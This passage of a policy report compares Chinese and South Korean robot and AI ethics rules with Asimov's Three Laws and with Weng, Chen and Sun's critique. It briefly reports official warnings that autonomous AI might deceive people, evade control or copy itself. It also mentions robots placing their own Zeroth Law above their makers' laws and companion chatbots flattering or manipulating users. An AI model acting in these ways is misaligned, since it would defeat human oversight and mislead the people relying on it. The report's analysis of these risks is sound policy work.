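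The new principles are clearer than the 2007 draft charter on some points. The draft only forbade users from modifying a robot illegally, whereas under the new principles they should not bypass or disable safety devices at all. The draft also required makers to protect information but did not explain how. Suppliers should now collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and give people a way to have it corrected or deleted.

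The ministries also mention dangers that Asimov would have recognised. They write that as AI becomes more autonomous, it might deliberately deceive people, evade human control or copy itself without anyone intending it to. They still address their response to people, who should monitor these risks and prepare ways to prevent or contain them.

The principles differ most from the Three Laws in having no order of priority. When two of them conflict, those involved should discuss the case and find a balance that suits it. Consider a care robot that watches an old man's bedroom at night in case he falls. Keeping its camera on all the time would be safer, but turning it on only when something has happened would give him more privacy. Under the Three Laws, preventing harm would come first, even if he told the robot to look away. Under the principles, the people involved would decide, and they might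 choose a floor sensor that detects a fall without filming him. Discussion is more likely than a fixed ranking to produce a sensible answer, but an engineer cannot program the robot until those people agree.

The government plans to follow up with explanatory guides and checklists for particular sectors. Ethical standards for individual fields are supposed to build on the national principles, so a robot charter under Article 18 would now have to build on them too.

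## China's ethics rules and standards for humanoid robots

China treats humanoid robots as a separate category, unlike South Korea, whose pavement rules apply to robots of any shape and depend mainly on weight and speed. China also has separate rules for AI services that imitate a human personality, with or without a body. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads much of the work on robots. Of the five main texts in this table, only the last two are binding.

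| Text | Author | Who has to act | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for humanoid robot governance, July 2024 | Shanghai Law Society and four other bodies | Developers, makers, sellers and users | Voluntary |
| Standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI, February 2026 | A standards committee under MIIT | Authors of future standards, and later makers | A plan; each standard is voluntary unless the state makes it mandatory |
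| Identity code for every humanoid robot, June 2026 | The same committee, with two electronics institutes | Makers | A technical specification, so voluntary unless a law requires it |
| Measures on AI ethics review, April 2026 | MIIT and nine other state bodies | Universities, companies and others that develop AI | Binding, with penalties under other laws |
| Measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026 | Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments | Companies that offer such services | Binding |

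### AI principles and industrial policy before 2024

Before 2024, China seems to have produced no ethics code for robots comparable to South Korea's draft charter of 2007. Chinese bodies wrote about the ethics of AI as a whole, even when they enlisted a roboticist. In 2018 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence chose Chen Xiaoping, who ran the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, to set up an ethics committee. According to Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019), he was to draw up guidelines for AI.

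In September 2021, a national expert committee published *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. The norms contain six basic requirements, such as protecting privacy and keeping AI controllable, and 18 more specific ones. They offer guidance to people and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI, so they apply to a robot maker mainly as a software developer.

In a policy paper, *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* (2023), MIIT described humanoid robots as a possible successor to the computer, the smartphone and the electric vehicle. The ministry wanted Chinese companies to mass-produce humanoids by 2025, and two or three of them to have global influence by then. It also wanted to "explore" effective ways of governing the robots by the same date. As in Japan and South Korea, officials first took up robot governance as one item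 in an industry plan.

### The Shanghai guidelines of July 2024

The Shanghai Law Society presented the *Guidelines for Humanoid Robot Governance* at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 6 July 2024. Four other bodies signed them: a humanoid robot innovation centre backed by national and local government, the city's AI industry association, its AI standards committee, and a research base of the Shanghai courts. Other organisations that research, make, use or govern humanoid robots may also sign. Under Article 30, signatories follow the guidelines voluntarily.

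Shi Weidong, a vice-president of the law society, said the society would keep revising the guidelines and publish the changes to prepare for standardised legal documents (China Electronics News, 2024). The guidelines are therefore closer to a trial draft for future law than to a finished code.

News coverage could easily have given readers abroad a different impression. SCMP's *China's Laws of Robotics* (2024) reported that "Shanghai" had published the guidelines and called the five authors industry organisations, although one is a society of lawyers and another belongs to the courts. In *China proposes guidelines for future humanoid development*, Oitzman (2024) saw a resemblance to the Three Laws in two phrases the newspaper had quoted: humanoids should not threaten "human security" and should "safeguard human dignity".

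The first phrase comes from Article 3, which concerns how people design and use the robots. The Chinese word translated as "security", *anquan*, also means safety, so the article covers a robot that falls on a child as well as one that a criminal uses as a weapon.

Article 6 also differs between the English and Chinese versions. The English version calls for designers and makers to ensure "the preservation of human life, dignity, and freedom", which might suggest a duty to rescue people. The Chinese version only forbids endangering them, so it has no counterpart to the inaction clause of Asimov's First Law.

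Seven of the 30 articles promote the industry, for instance through investment and the protection of intellectual property. Another six deal with managing risk, and these contain most of the practical duties:

- **Everyone involved:** developers, makers, sellers and users must meet their obligations under existing law.
- **Users:** they should receive training, and must not use robots for anything illegal, unethical or dangerous to society.
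- **Designers, makers and operators:** they should strengthen the protection of privacy and data.
- **Developers:** they should install a warning procedure and a way to interrupt the robot remotely if the user can no longer control it.

The guidelines also call for an emergency response system, a regular public report on the safety of humanoid robots worldwide, and education to keep users from becoming emotionally dependent on their robots.

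The remote interrupt in Article 22 is the most concrete safeguard. Japan's delivery robots must have a stop button that a passer-by can reach, but people may be too far from a humanoid to press one, or too afraid. The remote interrupt lets the developer stop the robot anyway, provided the robot is connected and somebody at the company is watching. But an intruder in the company's system might be able to use the same connection to stop every robot the company has sold.

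Cutting the power could make a two-legged robot fall. If the robot is carrying a patient, the interrupt has to make it put the patient down first. Article 22 leaves developers to decide how the interrupt should handle such cases. The article also applies when a robot might be about to violate "ethics", so developers have to decide what counts as a violation.

Article 19 comes closest to a rule for the robot itself. It requires humanoids in use to follow preset rules and programs when carrying out their tasks, and forbids unauthorised changes to the goal or the method. This requirement suits a factory arm that repeats a stored movement, but a humanoid controlled by a trained AI model works out its movements while it moves, and it ought to change its method when a child steps into its path. The article makes more sense if it lets the robot choose its movements but not its tasks, though a developer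 would still have to decide which choices count as movements and which as tasks.

Yang Qingfeng, an ethicist at Fudan University, wants to give robots more freedom than Article 19 seems to allow. He told Xinmin Weekly (2025) that people should regard humanoids not purely as tools but as a "potential other". He thinks developers should fix a robot's basic values rigidly but leave it some room to learn without supervision and not restrict its ability to evolve. But learning can change how a robot applies a fixed value. For example, a robot might keep its rule against hurting people but become worse at recognising a person under a blanket.

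A more immediate problem, according to Oitzman, was that no official safety standard for humanoid robots existed in July 2024, so every customer had to assess the risks before using one. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit was already working in a warehouse of the logistics company GXO, but in an area without people, much like a fenced industrial robot. The Shanghai guidelines set no limits on force or speed that would have allowed such robots to work among people. Article 13 instead calls for a unified system of technical standards.

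### The standards system of February 2026

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set up a committee in December 2025 to standardise humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts through a physical body. On 28 February 2026 the committee released its standards system, which more than 120 research institutes, companies and other organisations helped develop, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). A standards system sets out which standards a field needs, so makers cannot build robots to it until someone writes the individual standards.

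Huanqiu (2026), a Chinese news site, describes what each of the six parts covers.

| Part | What its standards cover |
|---|---|
| Basic and common | General specifications that apply across the field |
| Brain-like and intelligent computing | The data for the AI models that control robots, and how developers train and run these models |
| Limbs and components | Torsos, arms, legs, hands, and units for movement, sensing and communication |
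| Complete machines and systems | The whole robot, its system software, and how hardware and software work together |
| Application | Development, operation and maintenance for particular settings |
| Safety and ethics | Safety and compliance throughout a robot's life |

An earlier plan for the committee had only five parts. One covered safety, but none was devoted to AI models, and ethics appeared only as a subject for preliminary research. The final version reflects how much a humanoid's behaviour now depends on training. For example, a standard for hands will not help if a robot drops a cup because its training data contained too few cups.

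Liang Liang, the committee's secretary-general, and Jiang Lei, its vice-chair, called safety standards the most urgent. In China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026), they asked for standards for batteries, hardware reliability, and when a robot may decide for itself and when a person should intervene. They expected such standards to increase public trust and so speed up the use of robots.

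A standard on human intervention would have to specify when a person must step in, which the Three Laws leave to the robot's judgement. For example, a standards committee could require a care robot to wait for a nurse's approval before it lifts a patient. The nurse, or the manager who planned the shift, would then share responsibility for the result.

By the summer the committee had begun research on several mandatory national standards, according to Yin Chengxin, who is in charge of planning at its secretariat (Yang Pengyue, China Electronics News, 2026). Chinese law forbids companies to make or sell products that fail such standards. Yin also announced "red-line" standards for the industry's main risks, an accident database, and a system that would allow robots onto the market only if safety is part of their design.

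The framework for these standards combines active and passive safety. In car engineering, active safety prevents a crash, such as through better brakes, and passive safety limits injuries if one happens. A humanoid would need both sensors that detect people and padding that protects them when the sensors fail. Japan's advisers preferred passive safety in 2006. Reflections and dust can still disrupt a robot's perception in a factory, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

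Japan's committee had also wanted a shared accident record. The value of the Chinese database will depend on whether companies must report accidents and near misses, and on who is allowed to read the reports.

The committee's main difficulty is keeping up with humanoid technology, which Yin said changes from month to month and sometimes from week to week. The committee therefore wants companies to work on standards while they are still developing their prototypes, and to apply those standards when mass production begins. This involves the engineers who understand the machines best. It also gives the largest companies a chance to write their own designs into the standards, and the standards could omit hazards that none of these companies wants to pay to address.

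### The target of 100 standards by 2028

In August 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft guideline for a national standards system. The ministry aims to have at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028 and wants more than 200 companies to promote and apply them. The public could comment on the draft until 23 September.

The target is less demanding than it sounds, because Xinhua reported that Chinese and foreign bodies already had more than 100 humanoid standards in development or preliminary research. The number of standards is also a poor measure of safety, since a hundred standards could include sixty on connectors and data formats and none on how a robot should fall. Still, common connectors matter because China has over 400 humanoid models, more than half the world's total according to MIIT.

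The draft defines humanoid robots as AI-driven machines with human-like form and abilities that can carry out complex tasks autonomously. Because this definition includes autonomy, as South Korea's law does, it might exclude a humanoid that an operator controls remotely, even though such a robot could injure someone just as badly.

The ministry wants future standards to cover methods of grading what robots can do, requirements for robots in partly structured industrial settings, ethical requirements, and ways to assess a robot's social impact. An ethics standard is harder to write than one for a battery. Engineers can heat a battery until it fails and record the temperature, but there is no such test for whether a robot respects an old man's dignity when it undresses him. An ethics standard would probably have to define dignity in terms of things an inspector can check, such as whether the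 camera switches off in the bathroom.

In June 2026, MIIT and the regulator of state-owned companies launched a programme to put humanoids into regular use in selected settings by the end of the year, and to build the capacity to deploy them by the ten thousand. Many of these robots will start work before the 2028 deadline for the standards.

### An identity number for every robot

In June 2026 the standards committee launched a platform in Beijing to follow each humanoid robot from development to scrapping. Two institutes, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the Chinese Institute of Electronics, organised the drafting of a specification that requires an identity code for every humanoid. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) explains how the 29 characters divide up:

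- **Characters 1–2:** the country.
- **Characters 3–6:** the company.
- **Characters 7–12:** the model.
- **Characters 13–29:** the individual robot's serial number.

By mid-August more than 28,000 humanoid robots had received identity numbers, according to Yang Pengyue's newspaper. The Chinese number can be traced first to the robot's maker, whereas Japan's delivery robots carry a notification number that police can use to find the operator.

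After an accident, investigators could use the number to find other robots from the same series and check them for the same fault. The number alone would not show who owned the robot at the time, so owners or sellers would have to report each sale to the platform. The number also omits the software version. An update can change how a humanoid walks or grips without changing any of its parts, so two robots of the same model may behave differently. The platform covers maintenance and could record updates if makers submitted them.

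The scheme collects information about robots and, indirectly, about their owners. A platform that can trace a household robot from factory to scrapyard may also hold the address where it is kept. The organisers emphasise clear responsibility and more precise regulation, but they will need equally clear rules about who may look up an owner, especially if the robot has cameras.

### Ethics review for AI projects

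China's ethics review rules apply while a robot is still a project, earlier than the identity scheme, which covers existing robots. The rules build on the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), in which the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and other departments extended ethics review beyond medical experiments and animal tests. MIIT published draft measures specifically for AI in August 2025, and the final measures followed on 2 April 2026.

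China's ethics review rules apply to AI research and development in mainland China that may create ethical risks, for instance to life and health, human dignity or public order. Developing a humanoid that lifts patients out of bed would clearly be covered. A care home that buys the robot would probably not need a review, because it is not developing anything.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an English translation, from which one can work out what the maker of the lifting robot would have to do:

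1. The head of the project applies to the company's own ethics committee. The application describes the algorithms, data, tests and expected users, assesses the ethical risks and includes an emergency plan.
2. At least five committee members meet, with expertise in AI, its applications, ethics and law among them. They have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. The period can be longer in complex cases.
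3. If the project belongs to a category on a special national list, the company then applies for a second review. Government authorities assemble a group of experts, who examine the committee's opinion and respond within 30 days.
4. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of the experts' opinion.
5. The committee checks the project again, normally at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the list. It can suspend or end the project if the risks have changed.

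A company without a suitable committee can commission an outside service centre. Projects no riskier than everyday life qualify for a simpler review by two or more committee members.

Committees consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. For the lifting robot, the most useful question is whether users can control it and intervene in its basic operation. Reviewers must also ask whether the system can cope with extreme situations and interference. But they judge a plan and its supporting evidence, and the measures set no limit on how hard the robot may grip. A committee could approve the project even though no safety standard for the grip exists yet.

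The special list has three categories, which already appeared in MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), the public draft:

- "human-computer fusion" systems with a strong effect on people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

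In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write that companion robots may fall into the first category and highly autonomous industrial robots into the third. The first suggestion is doubtful, because "fusion" describes a powered suit or a brain implant better than a robot that talks to its user. The third category fits humanoids more clearly, because a machine that decides for itself how to lift a frail person creates a health risk.

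The final measures improved on the draft in two ways that matter for robots. They made privacy a separate subject of review, which is appropriate for machines that carry cameras into bedrooms, and they barred service centres from carrying out both the first and second reviews of the same project.

A company's own committee conducts the first review, which is an obvious weakness. The measures require companies to let their committees work independently, but each committee depends on its company for staff, offices and money. Geopolitechs calls the second review a safeguard for high-risk projects. South Korea's certification institute has a similar conflict of interest, though it at least does not belong to the manufacturer.

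Geopolitechs also overstates how many organisations need an ethics committee by saying that every company and university that develops AI must have one. The measures refer to Article 4 of the 2023 rules, which requires organisations in AI, medicine or the life sciences to have one if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. The maker of the lifting robot would need a committee, but a company that uses AI to sort screws might not.

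The measures set no fines of their own, and Article 32 leaves punishment to the law on scientific and technological progress and to other laws, as a rough translation in b2fxxx's *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) shows. For most companies, the more immediate threat is that a committee or the experts behind it will stop a project.

### Rules for AI that acts like a person

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that behave like people. One commentator called them China's new version of the Three Laws. The regulator and four other departments issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, as Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) notes.

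The rules are mainly about companion chatbots. They cover services for the public in mainland China that use AI to simulate a human personality, way of thinking and style of communication in continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and teaching software are exempt unless they also involve such interaction.

Duan and colleagues divide the main prohibitions into three groups. A service must not encourage suicide or self-harm, or verbally abuse its users. It must not flatter them excessively or make them emotionally dependent in ways that harm their real relationships. It also must not manipulate their feelings to push them into unreasonable decisions, such as a bad investment.

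Companies that offer human-like AI services must make clear that the user is dealing with AI and get separate consent before training a model on conversations. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. A company must submit a safety assessment when it launches a service, significantly changes the service's technology, or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

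The draft required a person to take over the conversation in a crisis. Duan and colleagues describe a more graduated response in the final version. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service should respond soothingly and encourage the user to seek help. If the user's life or health is clearly in danger, or the user faces a clear risk of major financial loss, the company must intervene more actively and, where necessary, contact a guardian or an emergency contact. This gives companies more choice than a compulsory handover, and it may reach more people, because a small company cannot keep trained staff ready for every conversation at night. However, it also means that more users who are in danger will be talking to a machine instead of a person.

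This duty is closer to Asimov's First Law than anything in the Japanese, South Korean or Shanghai texts, because it requires help against a danger that the machine did not cause. A chatbot company that recognises that a user is suicidal and does nothing breaks the rules. However, the duty falls on the company, not the chatbot. It is also narrower than the First Law, which sets no threshold for how clear or serious the danger must be.

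China's ban on flattery addresses a fault that Asimov's First Law can produce. In Asimov's "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because it regards hurt feelings as harm, and its lies leave them worse off. A companion service that followed the First Law in the same way would break the Chinese rules.

Sarah Zhao, a lawyer who reviewed these and other recent Chinese rules in *China's new AI rules*, sums them up in the principle that AI should "assist people, not harm, deceive or exploit them". This sounds like Asimov's laws, but a company's lawyers have to work with user thresholds, consent forms and assessment reports.

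Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compared the draft with laws in New York and California. She argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide how close to get to it, and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese draft assumes that users are vulnerable and also tries to protect their relationships with other people. The contrast is clearest in the draft's ban on emotional dependence. The two countries are closer on suicide, since California's 2025 law also requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts and respond.

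### Whether the rules reach robots

The definition of a human-like service does not depend on a screen, so Duan and colleagues treat a children's companion toy as a typical robot to which these concerns apply. They leave out factory arms and delivery machines that only carry out instructions. A toy rabbit that regularly comforts a child could therefore be covered, while a humanoid that stacks boxes would be excluded however human it looked.

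The lawyers doubt that a body makes emotional dependence more likely, because many robots still look and move quite unlike people, while a voice or a text leaves more to the imagination. They think a body adds physical danger and a new threat to privacy, since a robot can enter a room and record people who have not noticed it. They find that China's privacy law provides a basic framework but little practical guidance for a machine that is always present and sensing.

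A companion robot with a lifelike face, made for old people, could come under several rules at once. The measures on human-like services govern what it says, the ethics review covers the project, and future standards will cover collisions and emergency stops. There may be a gap between these rules, because a project can skip the second review, which experts carry out, if it already needs an official approval or filing that has ethics as a condition. Duan and colleagues suggest that a filing under the rules on human-like services might qualify. If the authorities accept that, a check on the robot's conversation could replace the expert review of its physical parts, such as its arms.

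The same lawyers list two questions that are still unsettled in Chinese law: who is responsible when a robot's own decision causes damage, and how much authority the robot has in care and medicine. Suppose an old woman tells her companion robot that she wants to die. The company may have to contact her son. It is unclear whether the robot should also hold her arm if she walks towards the balcony, and who would be responsible if this broke her wrist.

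## Weng, Chen and Sun's case against the Three Laws

In *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009), three researchers from Taiwan, Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun, argued that Asimov's laws could not keep real robots safe. They doubted that a model based on the Three Laws "can ever be a suitable foundation" for a robot's moral agency, and proposed building limits into the robot's code instead. Weng later proposed two robot statutes for Japan.

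Weng, Chen and Sun had described the underlying problem two years earlier in *The Legal Crisis of Next Generation Robots* (2007). They wrote that robots were moving from "action intelligence" to "autonomous intelligence", which lets them adapt to complex surroundings and interact with people. They expected the rules for industrial robots, which rely mainly on fences, to stop working once robots made that change.

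For the 2009 paper, Weng, Chen and Sun reviewed the Japanese and South Korean preparations for such robots, including METI's reports. The South Korean ministry had postponed its ethics charter, which was still a draft. They therefore had no example of an official ethics code being applied to household robots, and their case rests on argument. PhysOrg's article about the paper, *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws* (2009), nevertheless credits South Korea with the world's first official ethical guidelines for robots.

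### Open texture in law

Open texture is the lack of a fixed boundary in words such as "harm". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated it in 1961 with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it also bans bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Lawmakers can settle only the cases they foresee. Japan's traffic law avoids some of this uncertainty for delivery robots by setting measurable limits, such as a top speed of 6 km/h.

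Foresight Institute's *Robo-ethics paper and Open-Texture Risk*, a reply to the 2009 paper, gives an example in which the facts are not in doubt. A man finishes his coffee at a lunch counter and leaves a dime for the waitress. The man beside him slides the dime over to his own place, as if it were his tip. Most people would say that the second man stole something, even though the waitress still gets her dime, he never picked it up, and he had no legal duty to tip.

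Commercial law has the same difficulty. Under the United Nations convention on international sales, an offer must be "sufficiently definite", which requires, among other things, that it fix the price "expressly or implicitly". The legal scholar Kevin Ashley recounts in *Formalising Jurisprudence*, edited by Schweighofer, Araszkiewicz and colleagues (2019), how the Japanese legal logician Hajime Yoshino and his co-authors tried to model this phrase on a computer. They collected eight court decisions and used fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between yes and no, to measure how closely a new case resembled the old ones. They intended the program to teach law students how to argue such cases. A robot applying the word "harm" would have to decide without a file of precedents, and often within a second.

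Weng, Chen and Sun use the term "open-texture risk" for the danger from unpredictable interactions in an unstructured environment, such as a nursing home. In one of their examples, a robot that obeys the First Law must tell whether blood comes from surgery or violence. In both cases, one person cuts another with a blade. If the robot stops the surgeon, the patient may die, and if it ignores the attacker, it allows harm through inaction.

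The term combines two problems that need different solutions. Words like "harm" have no fixed boundary, and a nursing home produces situations nobody planned for. Taking words out of the robot's program would solve only the first problem, because a robot programmed only with forces and distances can still encounter an unplanned situation, such as a patient lying under a table.

### Anderson's moral objection

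Weng, Chen and Sun took their meta-ethical objection from the American philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, a 2005 symposium paper, Anderson concluded that the laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whatever the moral status of the machine. She therefore had to make two arguments, one covering robots with moral standing, whose interests people would have to take into account, and one covering robots without it.

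The first argument uses Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", about Andrew, a household robot who wins his freedom in court but still has to follow the Three Laws. When he is walking to the library, some bullies order him to undress and take himself apart. He has to obey because the Second Law outranks the Third. He also can't defend himself, since he might hurt the bullies and break the First Law. He escapes only because a human friend arrives.

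Anderson judges Andrew by tests that philosophers have proposed for moral standing. Jeremy Bentham asked whether a being can suffer. Michael Tooley argued that a being can have a right only if it can have an interest that the right would further. Mary Anne Warren listed six traits of a person: sentience, emotion, reason, communication, self-awareness and moral agency. Andrew shows little emotion, but Anderson doesn't give this trait much weight because emotions often prevent people from acting morally. She finds that he meets most or all of the other requirements and concludes that laws that make him a slave are immoral.

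This argument applies only to robots with very advanced minds, and Anderson accepts that it would be hard to tell whether a real robot had such a mind. If a robot said it wished to be free, sceptics could reply that someone had programmed it to say so.

Anderson's second argument applies to much simpler machines. Immanuel Kant thought that people have no direct duties to animals but should still treat them well, because cruelty to animals hardens people towards each other. Anderson applies this to robots. The Three Laws leave Andrew defenceless against the bullies, who practise cruelty on him and then insult the man who rescues him. Kant's reasoning depends on the animal's resemblance to a human being, so it is stronger for a humanoid than for a box on wheels. Even a simple, unintelligent machine with a face and a voice might be similar enough.

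The second argument has a gap, because the Three Laws are rules for robots and do not permit people to do anything. Anderson concedes this in a note to the journal version, *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007). She answers that without further principles on how people should treat robots, it is natural to read the laws as permissive. But real robots come under other laws. The man who kicked a Pepper robot in Yokosuka could have faced a charge of damaging property, whatever rules its makers had programmed into it. The claim that cruelty to robots spreads to people is also psychological, and the insult in Asimov's story is not evidence for it.

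The laws could be changed slightly so that the robot obeys an order to damage itself only if the order comes from its owner. This would protect an ordinary machine from strangers who bully it, but it would not satisfy Anderson if the robot had moral standing. For ordinary machines, then, her argument is a stronger objection to Asimov's wording than to fixed rules in general. Letting the robot defend itself would be riskier, because a nurse or technician must be able to switch it off.

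Anderson does not reject the idea of ethical machines. She distinguishes computer ethics, in which a designer follows ethical principles when limiting what a machine can do, from machine ethics, in which the machine uses such principles to guide its own actions. By this distinction, METI's safety guidelines belong to computer ethics, so her objection to the Three Laws does not apply to them.

Anderson recommends that machine ethics start with programs that only advise people, because an adviser's own moral status does not matter. She was working on one, MedEthEx, which advised health care workers in a single type of situation. Such a program could weigh several duties that each allow exceptions, an approach she takes from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross had no procedure for deciding between conflicting duties, but Anderson thought a machine might learn one from experts' judgements of particular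 cases. She restated her case against the Three Laws in a 2011 book chapter, *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*.

### The objection from formality

Asimov wrote his laws in English, which robots in 2009 could not interpret. Weng, Chen and Sun call this the problem of formality. Weng told PhysOrg that people have written laws in natural language for 2,000 years, so it was easy for Asimov to use it in his plots. Chen added that the laws served a literary purpose and that their ambiguity leaves the responsibilities of developers, owners and governments unclear.

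This objection applies most strongly to the simplest machines. A robot vacuum cleaner cannot apply the rule "A robot may not injure a human being", because nothing in its program connects those words with the foot in front of it. An engineer has to translate the rule into something the machine can measure, such as pressure on a bumper.

Language models have since made much of the objection outdated. A current model can read the Three Laws, explain them and tell a photograph of an operation from one of a stabbing, and researchers have begun to test how robots behave when such a model controls them under written rules. The difficulty that Hart described remains, for people as well as robots. A robot that understands English perfectly may still not know whether a painful injection, a tattoo or a boxing match counts as harm, because competent speakers disagree.

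Foresight Institute argued in 2009 that any formal specification leaves gaps, and that a machine needs some kind of common sense to fill them. It described this as "the hard problem of AI itself", not a difficulty specific to robot ethics. If so, Weng, Chen and Sun could not avoid the problem simply by replacing Asimov's laws with another formal system.

### The objection from regulation

A robot that could interpret the laws as well as a judge would pose a different danger, according to Weng, Chen and Sun, because it might set its own values above the laws. Asimov imagined this in *Robots and Empire*, where robots work out the Zeroth Law and give it precedence over the laws that their makers built in.

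The problem begins with discretion, which judges use when a legal text does not settle a case. *The three laws of robotics revisited* (Schild and Zeleznikow, 2008) starts from a film based on one of Asimov's stories and studies how a computer program might model judicial discretion. A higher court can correct a judge who misinterprets a statute, but its correction would come too late for a robot that has already pulled a patient away from a surgeon.

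Weng also worried about the consequences for law. He told PhysOrg that if robots could interpret legal language exactly, people would have to consider giving them legal status and rights, and there might one day be robot lawyers and judges. Robots might learn deceit, hypocrisy and greed from people as well as kindness. He therefore wanted to keep them at a distance from the human legal system.

The regulation objection, in its full form, assumes an advanced mind with values of its own, while the formality objection assumes a machine that cannot understand its instructions at all. No robot in 2009 could have had both problems, but a robot with a language model might. It could understand the First Law well enough to find an unexpected interpretation of it and still misjudge what is happening around it.

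### Safety Intelligence

As an alternative to the Three Laws, Weng, Chen and Sun propose built-in limits on a robot's autonomy that serve only safety, which they call Safety Intelligence. The word "intelligence" is a little misleading, because the limits are meant to restrict the robot's other abilities. They would not have to make the robot good, obedient or useful.

Chen explained to PhysOrg that Asimov makes safety depend on the robot's own intelligence, whereas their framework divides the work among several levels. He named three, which might work as follows for a robot that lifts patients:

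- **Safety Intelligence embedded in the robot:** the arms stop when the pressure on the patient's body exceeds a limit.
- **The way people and robots work together:** a nurse stands beside the bed and confirms each lift.
- **Legal regulation of the robot's use and code:** the hospital may use the robot only for patients up to a certain weight, and nobody may alter the pressure limit without approval.

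This division is the most practical part of the proposal. If the pressure sensor fails, the nurse may still notice that the patient is in pain. If the hospital assigns too few nurses, an inspector can step in. The Three Laws have no second level, so safety depends entirely on the robot's brain.

The levels also resemble the risk assessment and the statutory duties on employers that Japan already had. Weng, Chen and Sun added the idea that the law should directly regulate an autonomous robot's code as well as the fence around it.

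### A third existence and a ban on human-like minds

Weng, Chen and Sun wanted the law to recognise a new category, the "third existence", for robots that look and behave like living beings but are not self-aware. They call living beings the "first existence" and lifeless objects the "second existence". The law treats robots as property, and Weng, Chen and Sun thought a separate status would make it simpler to divide responsibility after an accident.

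The status alone does not seem enough to do this. If a care robot drops a patient after a software update, someone still has to decide how much the maker, the hospital and the update's developer should pay, whether the robot counts as property or as a third existence. Legislators could settle that by statute without creating a new category, as South Korea later did in part by requiring operators of pavement robots to have insurance.

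The definition also covers the wrong machines, because it depends on whether a robot resembles a living thing. A toy dog does so much more than a box-shaped delivery robot, even though the delivery robot could weigh 500 kg under South Korea's limits. The category might be more useful for problems that come from resemblance, such as Anderson's worry about cruelty or the emotional dependence that China's rules on human-like services are meant to prevent.

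Weng, Chen and Sun also leaned towards prohibiting "human-based intelligence" in robots, meaning higher cognitive abilities that allow abstract thought and new ways of looking at one's surroundings. They thought it could cause problems and was unnecessary, since the aim of robotics was to invent useful tools rather than imitation people.

The ban fits the rest of their case well, because Anderson's first argument and the regulation objection both concern robots with advanced minds. Neither would apply in a world without such robots, and Weng, Chen and Sun would then have to solve only the problems of simpler machines.

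But the ban also has an open texture. PhysOrg notes that researchers have no universally accepted definition of human intelligence and little agreement on what human-based intelligence would be. An inspector can measure a robot's speed but has no obvious way to test whether it is thinking abstractly. If a delivery robot works out an unfamiliar way around a fallen tree, it has arguably found a new way of looking at its surroundings. Lawmakers would have to choose a measurable substitute, such as a list of prohibited tasks, and developers could then build machines that fall just outside it.

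Keeping robots away from human language, which Weng saw as a benefit of the plan, also has a drawback, because a care robot that understands "stop, you're hurting me" is safer than one that does not. Weng was concerned about legal language, but statutes consist largely of ordinary words, so a robot that understands ordinary language will also understand much legal language.

### Legal Machine Language

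At the lowest level of their framework, Weng, Chen and Sun wanted to replace laws in ordinary language with a Legal Machine Language. Chen described it as a combination of "Code is Law" and "Embedded Ethics". The first phrase comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who observed that software can control behaviour as effectively as a statute. For example, a car that cannot exceed 100 km/h needs no police officer to enforce the limit. Embedded ethics means putting safe behaviour into the robot's code, so that the robot never has to interpret a rule.

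Weng, Chen and Sun (2008), in *Safety Intelligence and Legal Machine Language*, had already outlined how this might work. The language would use non-verbal information from the robot's sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that move it) to protect people and robots. Engineers would design a "biomorphic nerve reflex system", and legal scholars would define what counts as safe.

The model is a reflex such as pulling one's hand away from a hot stove. The signal travels through the spinal cord, and the hand moves before the brain registers the pain. If a robot's arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second and the robot takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a person in its camera image and plan a new movement, the arm travels 20 cm before it begins to brake. If a touch sensor can trigger the brakes directly within 0.01 seconds, the arm travels only 5 mm. Speed would be a good reason to use reflexes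 even if the robot understood language perfectly.

A reflex can't solve Weng, Chen and Sun's puzzle about blood, though. The pressure of a scalpel and the colour of blood may be the same in an operation as in an attack, so the robot needs to understand the situation to tell them apart. A reflex can limit the robot's own movements, but like the speed limiter on a delivery robot, it can't prevent harm through inaction.

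Reflexes can also conflict. If a motor overheats while the robot is holding a patient, a reflex that protects the robot would switch off the motor, and one that protects the patient would keep it running. Someone has to decide in advance which reflex takes priority. Most people would put the patient first, just as Asimov ranks the First Law above the Third.

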